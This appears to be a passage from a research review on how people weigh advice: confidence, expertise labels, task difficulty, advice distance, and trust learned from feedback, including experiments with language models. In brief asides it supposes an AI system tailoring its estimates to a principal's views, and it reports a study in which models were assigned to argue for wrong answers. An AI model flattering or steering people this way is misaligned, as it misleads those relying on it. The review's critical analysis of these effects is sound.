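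Sah and colleagues tested this against the confidence heuristic with a task in which judges did revise their estimates. In the first study, 184 judges guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to ten-pound bands. They then saw which band a fictional advisor favoured and the advisor's confidence in it, which averaged 95% for confident advisors and 30% for modest ones. For the first five photographs, accurate advisors always named the right band and inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands. The judges learned the true weight each time.

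Under these conditions, the judges gave more weight to accurate advisors (0.85 on average) than to inaccurate ones (0.50), and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference. Confidence did affect how credible they found the advisor. On a five-point scale, confident advisors who were right scored 4.00 and modest ones 3.67, while confident advisors who were wrong scored 2.23, below the 2.84 for modest ones who were wrong.

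In the second study, 377 people judged five photographs each. Some learned after every photograph how close the advisor had been, some never learned, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, where accuracy earned them at most two. The table gives the average weight of advice, first by the advisor's confidence and then by the advisor's accuracy.

| Information about the advisor's accuracy | Confident | Modest | Accurate | Inaccurate |
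|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For sale, bought at least once | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| For sale, never bought | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

When judges got the information for free, accuracy was again the deciding factor, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.63 could be due to chance. Judges without the information followed the confident advisor much more and could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. The bottom two rows show the same contrast, but those judges chose whether to buy the information, so the ones who bought it may have differed in other ways.

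Judges were also less likely to check a confident advisor. When the advisor was confident, 35% of judges bought information at least once, compared with 53% when the advisor was modest. Confidence thus increased the weight of advice and made judges less likely to discover when the confidence was unjustified.

Sah and colleagues computed these weights from absolute distances, which don't distinguish movement toward the advice from movement away from it. The weights of about 0.5 for advisors whom judges had watched fail may therefore overstate how much the judges followed their advice.

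Following a confident stranger this closely isn't necessarily a mistake. If the advisor's errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the band, 95% confidence in a ten-pound band implies a typical error of about 2.6 pounds, and 30% confidence implies about 13. Suppose the judge's own typical error is 15 pounds, a figure that isn't from the study. The best weight is then 0.97 for the confident advisor and 0.57 for the less confident one. People without any information gave weights of 0.93 and 0.60. The stated confidence wasn't honest, but they responded to it about as strongly as they should have if it had been.

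Judges were more cautious in rating the advisor than in following the advice. Those who couldn't check the confident, accurate advisor's accuracy gave it a credibility score of 3.54, well below the 4.41 from judges who had seen the advisor succeed, but the two groups moved about equally far toward the advice (0.89 and 0.84). A principal who expresses reservations about an AI system may likewise follow it as closely as someone who has none, so asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring how closely they follow it.

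### The judge's own confidence

Judges give advice less weight when they are more confident in their own answers. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked 50 people in a university library in China to estimate the number of coins in six photographed jars. The participants then saw an unnamed advisor's estimates, each 20% above or below the true number, and estimated again. They rated their confidence in their own answers and their trust in the advice from 0 to 6.

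The average weight of advice was 0.24. Each extra point of decision makers' confidence in their own answer was associated with a weight about 0.07 lower, and each extra point of trust in the advice with a weight about 0.08 higher. Together, the two ratings accounted for half of the variation in weight between people. The ratings were largely separate, since people who were more confident in their own answer did not trust the advice significantly less.

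Wang and Du conclude that people discount advice because they are very confident in themselves and have little trust in the advisor. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that people discount advice. The average confidence rating was 3.43, only slightly above the middle of the scale. The trust questions asked whether the advice was accurate and close to the true value, so they measured beliefs about accuracy rather than about honesty or goodwill. Participants also answered these questions after making their final estimates, when those who had followed the advice had a reason to rate it highly.

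An advisor's goodwill may matter apart from their competence. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said they would choose advisors mainly for competence, but were more likely to seek advice from those who had expressed positive feelings toward them. The experiment concerned whom people ask, so it doesn't show whether they give a friendly advisor's advice more weight.

### Expert labels and track records

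An expert's advice can carry more weight because of the label "expert", because the advice is better, or because the judge believes it is better. Experiments often change all three at once. In Wang and Du's third study, 104 people received coin estimates from an adviser who was supposedly trained or untrained. They gave the trained adviser a weight of 0.51 and the untrained one 0.20.

This gap can't be attributed to the label alone, because Wang and Du made the situation realistic by giving the trained adviser better estimates, which were also closer to the participants' own. Participants believed each adviser's estimates came from one person, but both sets were averages from 50 people in a pilot study. Averaging removes much of the random error in individual guesses, so either adviser may have deserved more weight than a typical individual. Higher trust ratings accounted for roughly half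 the gap between 0.51 and 0.20, so they didn't capture everything that made people follow the expert.

Judges give more weight to more accurate advice. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, count this among the most robust results in the field, citing Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Soll and Larrick (2009). People can tell very good advice from very bad advice even when they know nothing about the advisor, probably because very bad advice looks implausible. They do better with feedback. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, described in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, judges who could learn from the correct answers gave good advisors a weight of 0.52 and poor ones 0.26.

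Önkal and colleagues tested the effects of an advisor's label and track record separately. Participants forecast the next weekly price of real but unnamed stocks from the Istanbul exchange, saw an advisor's forecast, and could then revise their own. All groups received the same advice on the 12 stocks that counted toward the results.

In the first experiment, 107 business students were in three groups that differed only in what they had seen beforehand. One group had watched the advisor make 12 forecasts with an average error of about 3%, another had watched 12 with an average error of about 15%, and a control group had seen none. Students gave the advice a weight of 0.42 after the good record and 0.18 after the bad one, which was no lower than in the control group. When Önkal and colleagues recomputed the weights from absolute distances, as Sah and colleagues had done, the weights were 0.44,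 0.42 and 0.39, and the effect of the record disappeared. The students who had seen the bad record often changed their forecasts, but apparently not always toward the advice.

The second experiment replaced the track record with a description of the source. Of 93 students, some read that the forecasts came from a well-known financial analyst, some that they came from a taxi driver, and some read nothing about the source. Turkish taxi drivers often discuss the economy with passengers, so the taxi driver was a more plausible source than it may seem. The average weights were 0.47 for the analyst, 0.24 for the taxi driver and 0.40 for the unnamed source. The difference between the analyst and the unnamed source was not significant. The students seem to have assumed that an unnamed source was competent, so attributing the forecasts to a well-known analyst did little to increase the weight they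 gave them.

The last two experiments combined labels with records, first for 65 students and then for 82 professionals who regularly give or receive financial advice.

| Advisor's label and earlier forecasts | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, accurate | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst, inaccurate | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver, accurate | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver, inaccurate | 0.16 | 0.25 |

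Önkal and colleagues conclude that students considered only the advisor's record, while professionals also considered status. The table supports only part of this. When the record was good, the analyst's label added 15 points among students and 11 among professionals. The student effect was not significant, but with only 15 to 18 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The two groups clearly differ in the second row, where a bad record reduced the analyst's weight by 31 points among students but only 9 among professionals. The professionals gave the analyst with a bad record about as much weight as a taxi driver with an excellent one.

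The averages in the table leave out forecasts that moved away from the advice or overshot it, which weakens this comparison. The excluded forecasts made up about 28% of the professionals' forecasts and roughly 11% of the students'.

The record also affected the two groups differently. Students changed 77% of their forecasts when an analyst had a good record but only 43% when the record was bad. Professionals changed around 80% or more regardless of the advisor's label or record. In terms of Himmelstein and Budescu's two stages, a bad record often led students to decline the advice outright.

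### Advice known to be useless

Labels and records don't always stop judges from using worthless advice, which should get a weight of 0. In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017), judges systematically moved toward advice that had been presented to them as useless. The shift remained after the researchers allowed for judges who had used the advice on purpose.

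They attribute it to judges anchoring on the advice instead of on their own first estimate. They also found that this pull was equally strong whatever the quality of the advice. On that account, part of the weight people give advice is deliberate and depends on what they think of the advisor. The rest is automatic, so discrediting an advisor would reduce only the deliberate part. Judges in the rainfall experiment gave a guessing advisor a weight of 0.08, which suggests how large the automatic part can be.

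Overuse of bad advice, like the discounting of good advice, makes the weights of different advisors more alike than they should be.

Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to treating every such pull as a bias. Someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust. The objection is a good one when the advice contains some information, as most advice from AI systems does. It doesn't justify the judges' answers in these experiments because, as Collins also says, any trace of an irrelevant number in an answer means the person hasn't adjusted enough.

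### A confident expert who is wrong

The confidence heuristic and respect for expertise are most dangerous when both lead judges to the same wrong answer. Sah and colleagues came close to testing this case in their first study. They told judges that the advisor had seen a full-body picture of each person, so judges had reason to think every advisor was better informed. The confident, inaccurate advisor was almost certain of estimates that were off by 20 to 40 pounds.

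With free feedback, judges recognized that this confident advisor was inaccurate and rated the advisor the least credible of all. Without that feedback, a judge whose own typical error is 15 pounds would have a typical error of about 29 pounds after giving the advice a weight of 0.93. At the weight of 0.60 that people gave modest advisors, the same wrong advice would leave a typical error of about 20 pounds. The judge would have done best to ignore the advice in both cases, but it added nearly three times as much error when the advisor was confident.

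Önkal and colleagues found no sign that failure hurts experts more because people expected more of them. Students gave the failed analyst and the failed taxi driver practically the same weight, and professionals still gave the analyst more. Visible failure hurts an advisor who claimed to be certain, at least in the ratings, but having an expert title doesn't seem to add to the harm.

The advisors in these experiments were human or presented as human, and they gave a number without reasons, so extending the results to a language model is an inference. Two findings favour it. Sah and colleagues' advisors communicated only in writing, so the effect of confidence doesn't depend on voice or appearance. *Trust is a two way street* also cites research in which people followed confident advisors even though confidence had little or no relation to accuracy, and even when the advisors inflated it to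 gain influence.

A language model's wording may be harder to check than the advice in these experiments. A judge can count whether an advisor who says "95%" is wrong about once in 20 times, but "clearly" implies no particular error rate. A long explanation gives a careful reader more chances to find a mistake, but a hurried reader may take its length as a sign of knowledge, much as Price and Stone's students took extreme probabilities. An experiment could separate these effects by holding the model's answer fixed, varying the wording and length, and measuring the weight of advice separately for right and wrong answers.

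### Deferring more and deferring well

A higher average weight on advice can go with worse decisions, so it matters to measure right and wrong answers separately. In Sah and colleagues' second study, people without feedback gave advice an average weight of about 0.78, but they gave inaccurate advisors as much weight as accurate ones. People with free feedback gave advice an average weight of about 0.68, and they gave accurate advisors 29 points more weight than inaccurate ones.

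Suppose a judge regularly hears from two advisors, one whose typical error is half the judge's and one whose typical error is twice the judge's. Under the earlier assumptions, the best weights for their advice are 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the error variance of the final estimate under various habits, averaged over the two advisors, with the judge's unaided variance set at 100.

| Weight on the better advisor | Weight on the worse advisor | Average weight | Average error variance |
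|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 163 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 140 |

The first three judges defer equally on average, but one halves the error variance and another would have done much better by ignoring both advisors. The last two rows show what could happen if every recommendation came in the same confident tone. A judge who discounts all advice heavily, giving it a weight of 0.3, still gains from it. If the tone raises both weights to 0.8, the judge makes excellent use of the better advisor but loses far more by following the worse one.

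## How task difficulty and the distance of the advice matter

The weight of advice also depends on how hard the question is and how far the advice is from what the judge already thinks.

"Hard" has three meanings in these experiments. A question can be hard because people's answers are far off, as when they estimate the size of a crowd of thousands rather than 20. It can be hard because it is complex, with more information to find and combine. It can also be hard because no one can check the answer, as with a question of taste.

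### Easy and hard questions

The best-known result comes from Gino and Moore's *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006, published in a journal in 2007). Judges guessed people's weight from photographs, with another participant's guess as the advice. In both studies, judges relied too little on advice for easy tasks and too much for hard ones, whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to seek it out.

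The extra weight on hard tasks is a mistake because the advisor faced the same task. If J and A are the error variances of the judge and the advisor, the best weight on the advice is J / (J + A). If a blurred photograph quadruples both variances, the best weight becomes 4J / (4J + 4A), which is the same number.

There is now serious doubt about the studies in *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*. Many Co-Authors is a website where people who published with Francesca Gino report who handled the data. In its entry on the paper, last updated in November 2024, Moore reports never having had the raw data and believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. Moore adds that a replication failed to confirm the results, and is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

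Other experiments support the claim that people give advice more weight on hard questions. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs of crowds. The hard photographs showed up to 5,000 people, and each easy photograph was a quarter of a hard one, enlarged to the same size. In the first experiment, people gave the advice about 15 percentage points more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones.

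That experiment can't show whether people overuse advice on hard questions, because the advice was always the correct number. The ideal weight on it was 1, so any extra weight improved the final estimate.

Bogert and colleagues mainly compared two labels for the advice. In the first experiment, half the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and the other half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by about 11 points on easy photographs and 14 on hard ones. In the second experiment, where everyone saw both labels, the algorithm label made no significant difference on easy photographs, but its effect was again larger on hard ones, by about 4 points.

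The extra 4 points appeared in all three experiments, but they are small compared with the 15 points that difficulty added regardless of the label. Two earlier studies also conflict with this finding. In one, difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithms, and in the other, people relied on algorithms less as the task got harder. Bogert and colleagues, who cite both studies, argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely.

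In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. On easy photographs, people gave this bad advice about 11 points less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. On hard photographs, the difference seems to have vanished. Bogert and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their coefficients if these use the coding the paper describes. It would also be unsurprising, because it is easy to see that a photograph of 15 people doesn't show 30, but hard to tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000. If so, people relied most on advice about the hard photographs, where they were least able to judge its quality.

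Complexity seems to increase reliance on advice too. Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek (2006), in *No decision‐maker is an Island*, gave decision makers access to an expert's advice while they gathered information for themselves. The more complex the task, the more they agreed with the expert. The increase probably reflects real influence, because decision makers should be less likely to reach the expert's answer on their own as tasks get more complex.

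Everyone in this study chose to get the advice, but typically only after completing more than three quarters of their own search. They formed a hypothesis first and used the later search to test it. Schrah and colleagues conclude that participants used the expert to be more accurate, not to save work. A principal who starts on a complex file by reading an AI system's recommendation works in the opposite order, and these results don't show how much the principal would agree with it.

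Among Bogert and colleagues' participants, those who received the algorithm's advice spent slightly less time on their guesses than those who received the crowd's advice, and felt more confident in their initial guesses. Neither difference was present on the first photograph, before anyone had seen advice.

### Mistaking one's own difficulty for the advisor's knowledge

Judges notice when a question is hard for them but not how hard it was for the advisor, which could produce the pattern that Gino and Moore reported. Suppose a judge and an advisor are always equally accurate, so the advice deserves a weight of 0.5. On a hard question, both their typical errors double. A judge who notices only the change in their own error will think their error variance is four times the advisor's and give the advice a weight of 4/5 = 0.8. On an easy question, both errors halve, and the same judge will give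 the advice a weight of 0.2.

Either mistake leaves the judge with 68% of their original error variance, when averaging would have left 50%. The mistake matters far more on the hard question, because the original variance there is 16 times as large.

This arithmetic doesn't show that judges reason this way. Wang and Du found that less confident judges give advice more weight, which is consistent with such reasoning. But the finding is equally consistent with judges being less confident because they actually know less than the advisor.

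Judges are sometimes right to think that a question is harder for them than for the advisor. Counting 5,000 heads in a photograph is hard for people and may be much easier for software, so it can be reasonable to trust an algorithm more on the hard photographs. The average of 5,000 people's guesses is less useful for those photographs if most people underestimate large crowds.

Other questions are hard for both people and AI systems. An AI system may be no better than a company director at forecasting whether a competitor will cut its prices next year, because both lack the necessary information. Counting the crowd and forecasting the price cut may feel equally hard to the director, so the director can't reliably judge from that feeling how accurate the system's advice will be.

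### Questions of taste

The evidence seems to conflict when nobody can check the answer. People apparently think little of a stranger's report on a matter of taste. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) describes an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, and others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women who had only the other woman's report predicted far more accurately, although both groups had expected the reverse. Even afterwards, both groups preferred the profile and photograph for their next date.

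Yet in Bailey and colleagues' pooled data, people moved further toward advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with one correct answer. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things as subjective. The speed-dating experiment was about personal enjoyment, and the women compared two kinds of information without revising an estimate of their own. Bailey and colleagues' category also includes stock forecasts, which are uncertain but not a matter of taste, so its high average may be weak evidence about how people use advice on matters of taste.

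In *Forecasting another's enjoyment versus giving the right answer*, Van Swol (2011) ran two experiments in which participants received advice from another participant, one on a task with a correct answer and one on a forecast about taste. On the task with a correct answer, the advisor's confidence was the more important predictor of whether participants accepted the advice. On the taste forecast, it mattered more whether they trusted the advisor and thought the advisor had similar values.

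Van Swol classes the taste forecast as having no correct answer, though one can ask people afterwards whether they enjoyed something. For forecasts of this kind, it makes sense to look for an advisor with similar values, because similar values make the advice more accurate. A restaurant critic who hates spicy food is a poor guide for someone who loves it, however much the critic knows. On a question of pure priorities, such as whether a hospital should expand its maternity ward or its hospice, shared values may be the best reason to follow someone's advice.

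In the second experiment, the judge and advisor talked face to face on video. Advisors gave more information on the taste forecast than on the task with a correct answer. Recommendations backed up with further information were more likely to be accepted, but only on the taste forecast. Van Swol did not control how much the advisors said, so pairs who got on well may have both talked more and agreed more. Still, standard trials, which give the judge only a number, may leave out much of what persuades people on questions of taste.

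### Near and distant advice

Advice distance is how far the advice lies from the judge's initial estimate. Researchers used to think that the weight judges give advice simply falls as distance grows. Yaniv sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that people gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Researchers explained this with social judgment theory, a 1960s theory of persuasion. According to the theory, people dismiss opinions too far from their own, so a moderately different message changes their minds more than an extreme one.

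Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that three categories were too coarse to show the real shape of the relationship between distance and advice use. They ran six experiments with 344 students, who estimated airline distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of events in German history. A computer generated the advice from each student's estimate, usually by raising or lowering it by a set percentage. The changes ranged from 5% to about 150%, with the largest in the later experiments.

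The weight of advice rose steeply at first, peaked at a distance of about 64% and then declined slowly. The rise appeared in all six experiments, but the decline was statistically significant in only three, and not when Schultze and colleagues combined the data.

The weight and the size of the shift can give opposite impressions of how much influence advice has. The table applies the curve for the combined data to a judge whose initial estimate of the distance between two capitals is 1,000 km. The weights are approximate and omit a small constant in the curve that did not differ significantly from zero.

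| Advice | Distance from initial estimate | Weight of advice | Shift | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 km | 5% | 0.15 | 8 km | 1,008 km |
| 1,200 km | 20% | 0.27 | 54 km | 1,054 km |
| 1,640 km | 64% | 0.32 | 205 km | 1,205 km |
| 2,500 km | 150% | 0.27 | 405 km | 1,405 km |

The judge gives the same weight to advice of 1,200 km and advice of 2,500 km, but the more distant advice moves the estimate 7.5 times as far. Extreme advice moves people most, although someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that people resist it.

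In all six experiments, the shift itself kept growing across the whole range of advice distances. This is a problem for social judgment theory, which predicts that the shift should shrink once advice becomes extreme. Schultze and colleagues prefer a simpler model in which a more distant opinion is a stronger stimulus and produces a bigger reaction, perhaps with diminishing returns. They acknowledge that the shift might have shrunk with even more distant advice.

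The result is also relevant to Liu and Sinchaisri's model, in which an advisor who wants the judge to reach a target recommends something beyond it. This strategy works only if judges still give weight to exaggerated advice, and they mostly do up to a distance of 150%. An advisor who wanted the judge in the table to end up near 1,400 km could recommend 2,500 km. However, the students had no particular reason to suspect their advisor of exaggerating, and a judge who suspected it might react differently.

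Advice close to the judge's own estimate gets little weight, mainly because most judges don't revise their estimate. In the first experiment, they kept their initial answer about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it, presumably because the two numbers seemed practically the same. But near advice also raised their confidence the most, and this gain disappeared once the advice was 35 to 40% away.

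Soll and colleagues found a similar increase in confidence when a good advisor agreed with the judge. Here the agreement was no evidence that the judge was right, because the computer had derived the "advisor's" estimate from the judge's own. An AI system that adjusted its estimates to fit what it knew of a principal's views would give equally baseless reassurance.

Distance may also account for part of the effect of difficulty. People's initial estimates are further off on hard questions, so accurate advice is further from those estimates. Suppose the typical distance is 10% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The curve then predicts a rise in weight from 0.22 to 0.32. That is 10 points, or two thirds of the 15 points that difficulty added in Bogert and colleagues' first experiment. An experiment could test this by varying difficulty while holding distance constant.

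Whether a judge should give distant advice less weight depends on who is more likely to be wrong. If the two errors are independent and unbiased, the average squared distance between the estimates is J + A, where J and A are the mean squared errors of the judge and the advisor. Suppose the advice is 50 away from the judge's estimate, which suggests, very roughly, that J + A is 2,500. A judge who knows that their own typical error is 10, so that J is 100, should give the advice a weight of 100/2,500 = 0.04. If the judge knows instead that the advisor's typical error is 10, then J is about 2,400 and the weight should be 2,400/2,500 = 0.96.

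A single disagreement is weak evidence about whether the judge or the advisor is wrong, but judges who overrate their own accuracy will tend to conclude that the advisor is. Schultze and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the students gave distant advice the right weight, because the computer generated the advice without regard to the true answer.

### Doctors and a cancer-risk algorithm

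*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* tested the effect of distance with real advice. In the study, 157 British general practitioners (GPs) read descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each one, they estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in GPs' software, and answered again. They had to retype their answer even if they didn't want to change it, so keeping it saved no effort.

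The GPs' initial estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the algorithm's on average, and they moved about 10 points toward it. The average weight on the algorithm's advice was 0.54, among the highest in the literature, but only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs kept their initial estimates in 29% of cases and adopted the algorithm's in 27%.

The further a GP's initial estimate was from the algorithm's, the more the GP shifted toward it. Each extra point of distance added about 0.78 points to the shift when the two estimates were close, and about 0.6 points when they were 50 points apart. As with the students, the shift never began to shrink as the distance grew.

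In an earlier study, 15 GPs used a cancer-risk algorithm in consultations with actors. The experienced doctors among them said that they ignored the algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgment, but the study didn't measure whether they did. The larger experiment suggests that such statements don't reliably predict what doctors do. However, its participants knew in advance that the experiment was about algorithms, and they may have been unusually open to them.

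An average weight of 0.54 was probably still too low. Apart from a little background about the visit, the descriptions contained only information that QCancer uses, so the GPs had no relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The best weight was therefore likely to be close to 1. It would be lower in a real consultation, where the doctor also sees the patient and may know their history.

Half the GPs had read that the algorithm was based on the records of 2.5 million patients and distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. Reading this made no significant difference to how far they moved their estimates, perhaps because most GPs already thought well of such tools.

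GPs also gave a range around each initial estimate, and those with wider ranges moved further toward the algorithm's advice. The study presents this as evidence that less confident people rely more on advice. But the analysis used the size of the shift rather than the weight given to the advice, and it did not account for how far the advice was from the initial estimate. Less confident GPs may have started further from the advice, and so moved further even if they gave it the same weight as other GPs did.

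## How trust in an advisor changes over repeated advice

Most judge-advisor experiments measure how people use advice from a stranger. In Yaniv's experiment on historical dates, for example, a different student advised on each question and nobody saw the correct answers, so the judges had little chance to learn whom to trust. A principal who hears from the same AI systems for years has many more chances. What they learn depends largely on whether they get outcome feedback, meaning they find out the correct answer after deciding.

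### Learning from the correct answers

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisors acquire a reputation. Three experiments measured the weight judges gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Judges quickly formed an opinion of an advisor but revised it unevenly, which implies that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. According to Yaniv, the judges responded to the quality of the advice but tended to discount both good and poor advice.

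A judge can reasonably lose more trust in an advisor after a wrong answer than they gain after a correct one. Suppose a judge thinks an advisor is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 60% of the time. A correct answer is 1.5 times as likely from the good advisor, so it raises the probability that the advisor is good from 50% to 60%. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the poor advisor, so it lowers that probability from 50% to 20%. The advisor then needs three or four correct answers to make up for one error.

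The imbalance is greater for very accurate advisors. If the judge wants to know whether an AI system is right 99% of the time or only 90%, it takes about 24 correct answers to offset one error. Most of the evidence about a good advisor therefore comes from its errors, which the judge may rarely see. If a system is wrong in one decision out of ten, and the judge learns the outcome of one decision in ten, the judge will see about one error in every 100 decisions. The next section covers whether people overreact when an algorithm errs.

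### Agreement as a sign of quality

Judges who never learn the correct answer can still observe how often an advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people use this agreement to evaluate advisors. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the box with more dots and rated their confidence. They then heard a virtual advisor's answer in a recorded voice and answered again. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant's initial answers were right about 70% of the time.

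In the first experiment, 46 people worked with four advisors, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. The more accurate advisors had more influence, even on participants who got no feedback.

This is possible because an accurate advisor will agree more often with a judge who is usually right. If the judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a two-choice question they agree with probability

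ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The probability that a judge and an advisor agree is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong and so choose the same wrong answer. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisors 62% of the time and with the worse ones 54% of the time, and can learn from the difference. If the judge is right only 59% of the time, the gap shrinks from 8 points to less than 4. A judge who is guessing agrees with every advisor half the time, so agreement reveals nothing about which advisors are better.

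The formula also assumes that the advisor reaches an answer independently of the judge. The table shows how misleading agreement can be when the advisor doesn't. It covers 20 decisions, of which the judge alone would get 14 right. The first advisor is hypothetical and always repeats the judge's answer. The other two match advisors from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment.

| | Always agrees | Agrees often | Often corrects the judge |
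|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the judge is right (14 decisions) | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Agrees when the judge is wrong (6 decisions) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total agreement | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Advisor's actual accuracy | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The first advisor catches none of the judge's six errors and the third catches five, but a judge who treats agreement as accuracy will think the first is perfect and the third is the worst. The judge is right slightly less often when the second advisor agrees (11 of 16 cases, or 69%) than when that advisor disagrees (three of four, or 75%).

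The second experiment, with 46 participants, included a fourth advisor who was both accurate and agreeable. Participants without feedback said they trusted agreeable advisors more, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on their answers, but agreement had a larger one. Accuracy mattered more to participants with feedback, but they still trusted and followed agreeable advisors more than equally accurate ones who disagreed more often.

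Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people without feedback can detect some differences in accuracy because they take their own confidence into account. An advisor who disagrees with a judge who is 95% sure is probably wrong, but disagreement is almost no evidence about the advisor when the judge is nearly guessing. Because people are right more often when they are confident, this method works better than counting agreements, and a judge can even use it to learn that the advisor is the more accurate of the two. It fails when the judge is confidently wrong for the same reasons as the advisor. This could easily happen to a principal whose opinions come from an AI system's own briefings, since the system will tend to agree with those opinions whether or not they are correct.

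Judges may also use agreement to decide whom to consult. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine online experiments in which 360 people got to know two advisors and then chose between them on each question. Without feedback, people chose the advisor who agreed with them more often 61% of the time in a dots task and 63% in a task about historical dates. With feedback in the dates task, they chose that advisor 52% of the time, showing no clear preference. However, the difference between 63% and 52% was not significant.

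When one advisor was accurate and the other agreeable, people without feedback split about evenly between them. Some always chose the accurate advisor, others always chose the agreeable one, and many were in between. With feedback, people chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time. So people who can't check the answers are drawn to agreement, but they don't reliably prefer it to accuracy.

### Conversations with language models

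In these experiments, the advisors gave answers without arguing for them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an advisor is when it is a language model that argues for its answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the model, in text conversations of up to five minutes each, and answered each question again after discussing it.

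The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's initial answer, so anyone who ended up with the model's answer had switched to it.

The first experiment had 123 participants, who saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the second had 128, who did not. In both, the last conversation was about a question that the participant had felt unsure of. The third experiment, with 420 participants, randomly assigned whether they received feedback and used only models that had always been right or always been wrong. Its last conversation was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always gave a wrong answer to it. In the fourth experiment,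 all 263 participants received feedback, and the advisor was either a language model or another participant. The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
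| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback followed a model with a good record much more than one with a bad record. People without feedback did not clearly distinguish between the two, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused people to distinguish between the models, because the researchers randomly assigned who received it.

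Learning from feedback that an advisor is reliable helps people on most questions, but it also makes them more likely to follow the advisor's occasional errors. In the third experiment, 67% of participants who had received feedback gave up a correct answer after a model with a perfect record argued against it, even though participants had been about 95% sure of that answer on average. Only 38% did so among those who had talked to an equally accurate model but never saw the correct answers.

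In the first experiment, 61% of people still followed a model right after seeing it get all four of its answers wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people were so unsure of their own answers.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before participants had any evidence about the advisor, the language model persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with. The figure was 90% after a perfect record, not a significant increase, but 55% after a record of two right and two wrong. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's view that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain, though the language model had a good reputation from the start.

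The conclusion is probably a little too strong. The figure started at 83%, so it had little room to rise, and the model argued for the correct answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones. In an exploratory comparison that corrected for this imbalance, a perfect record raised the model's success rate from 74% to 90%.

In the fourth experiment, language models succeeded in 83% of conversations and human advisors in 65%. A perfect record helped the models but did not significantly help the humans. The human advisors were ordinary participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the models'. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the models. Someone who learned that such an advisor had been right could still reasonably doubt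 the advisor's reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show how a principal would choose between a language model and a human specialist.

### Why people without feedback did not learn

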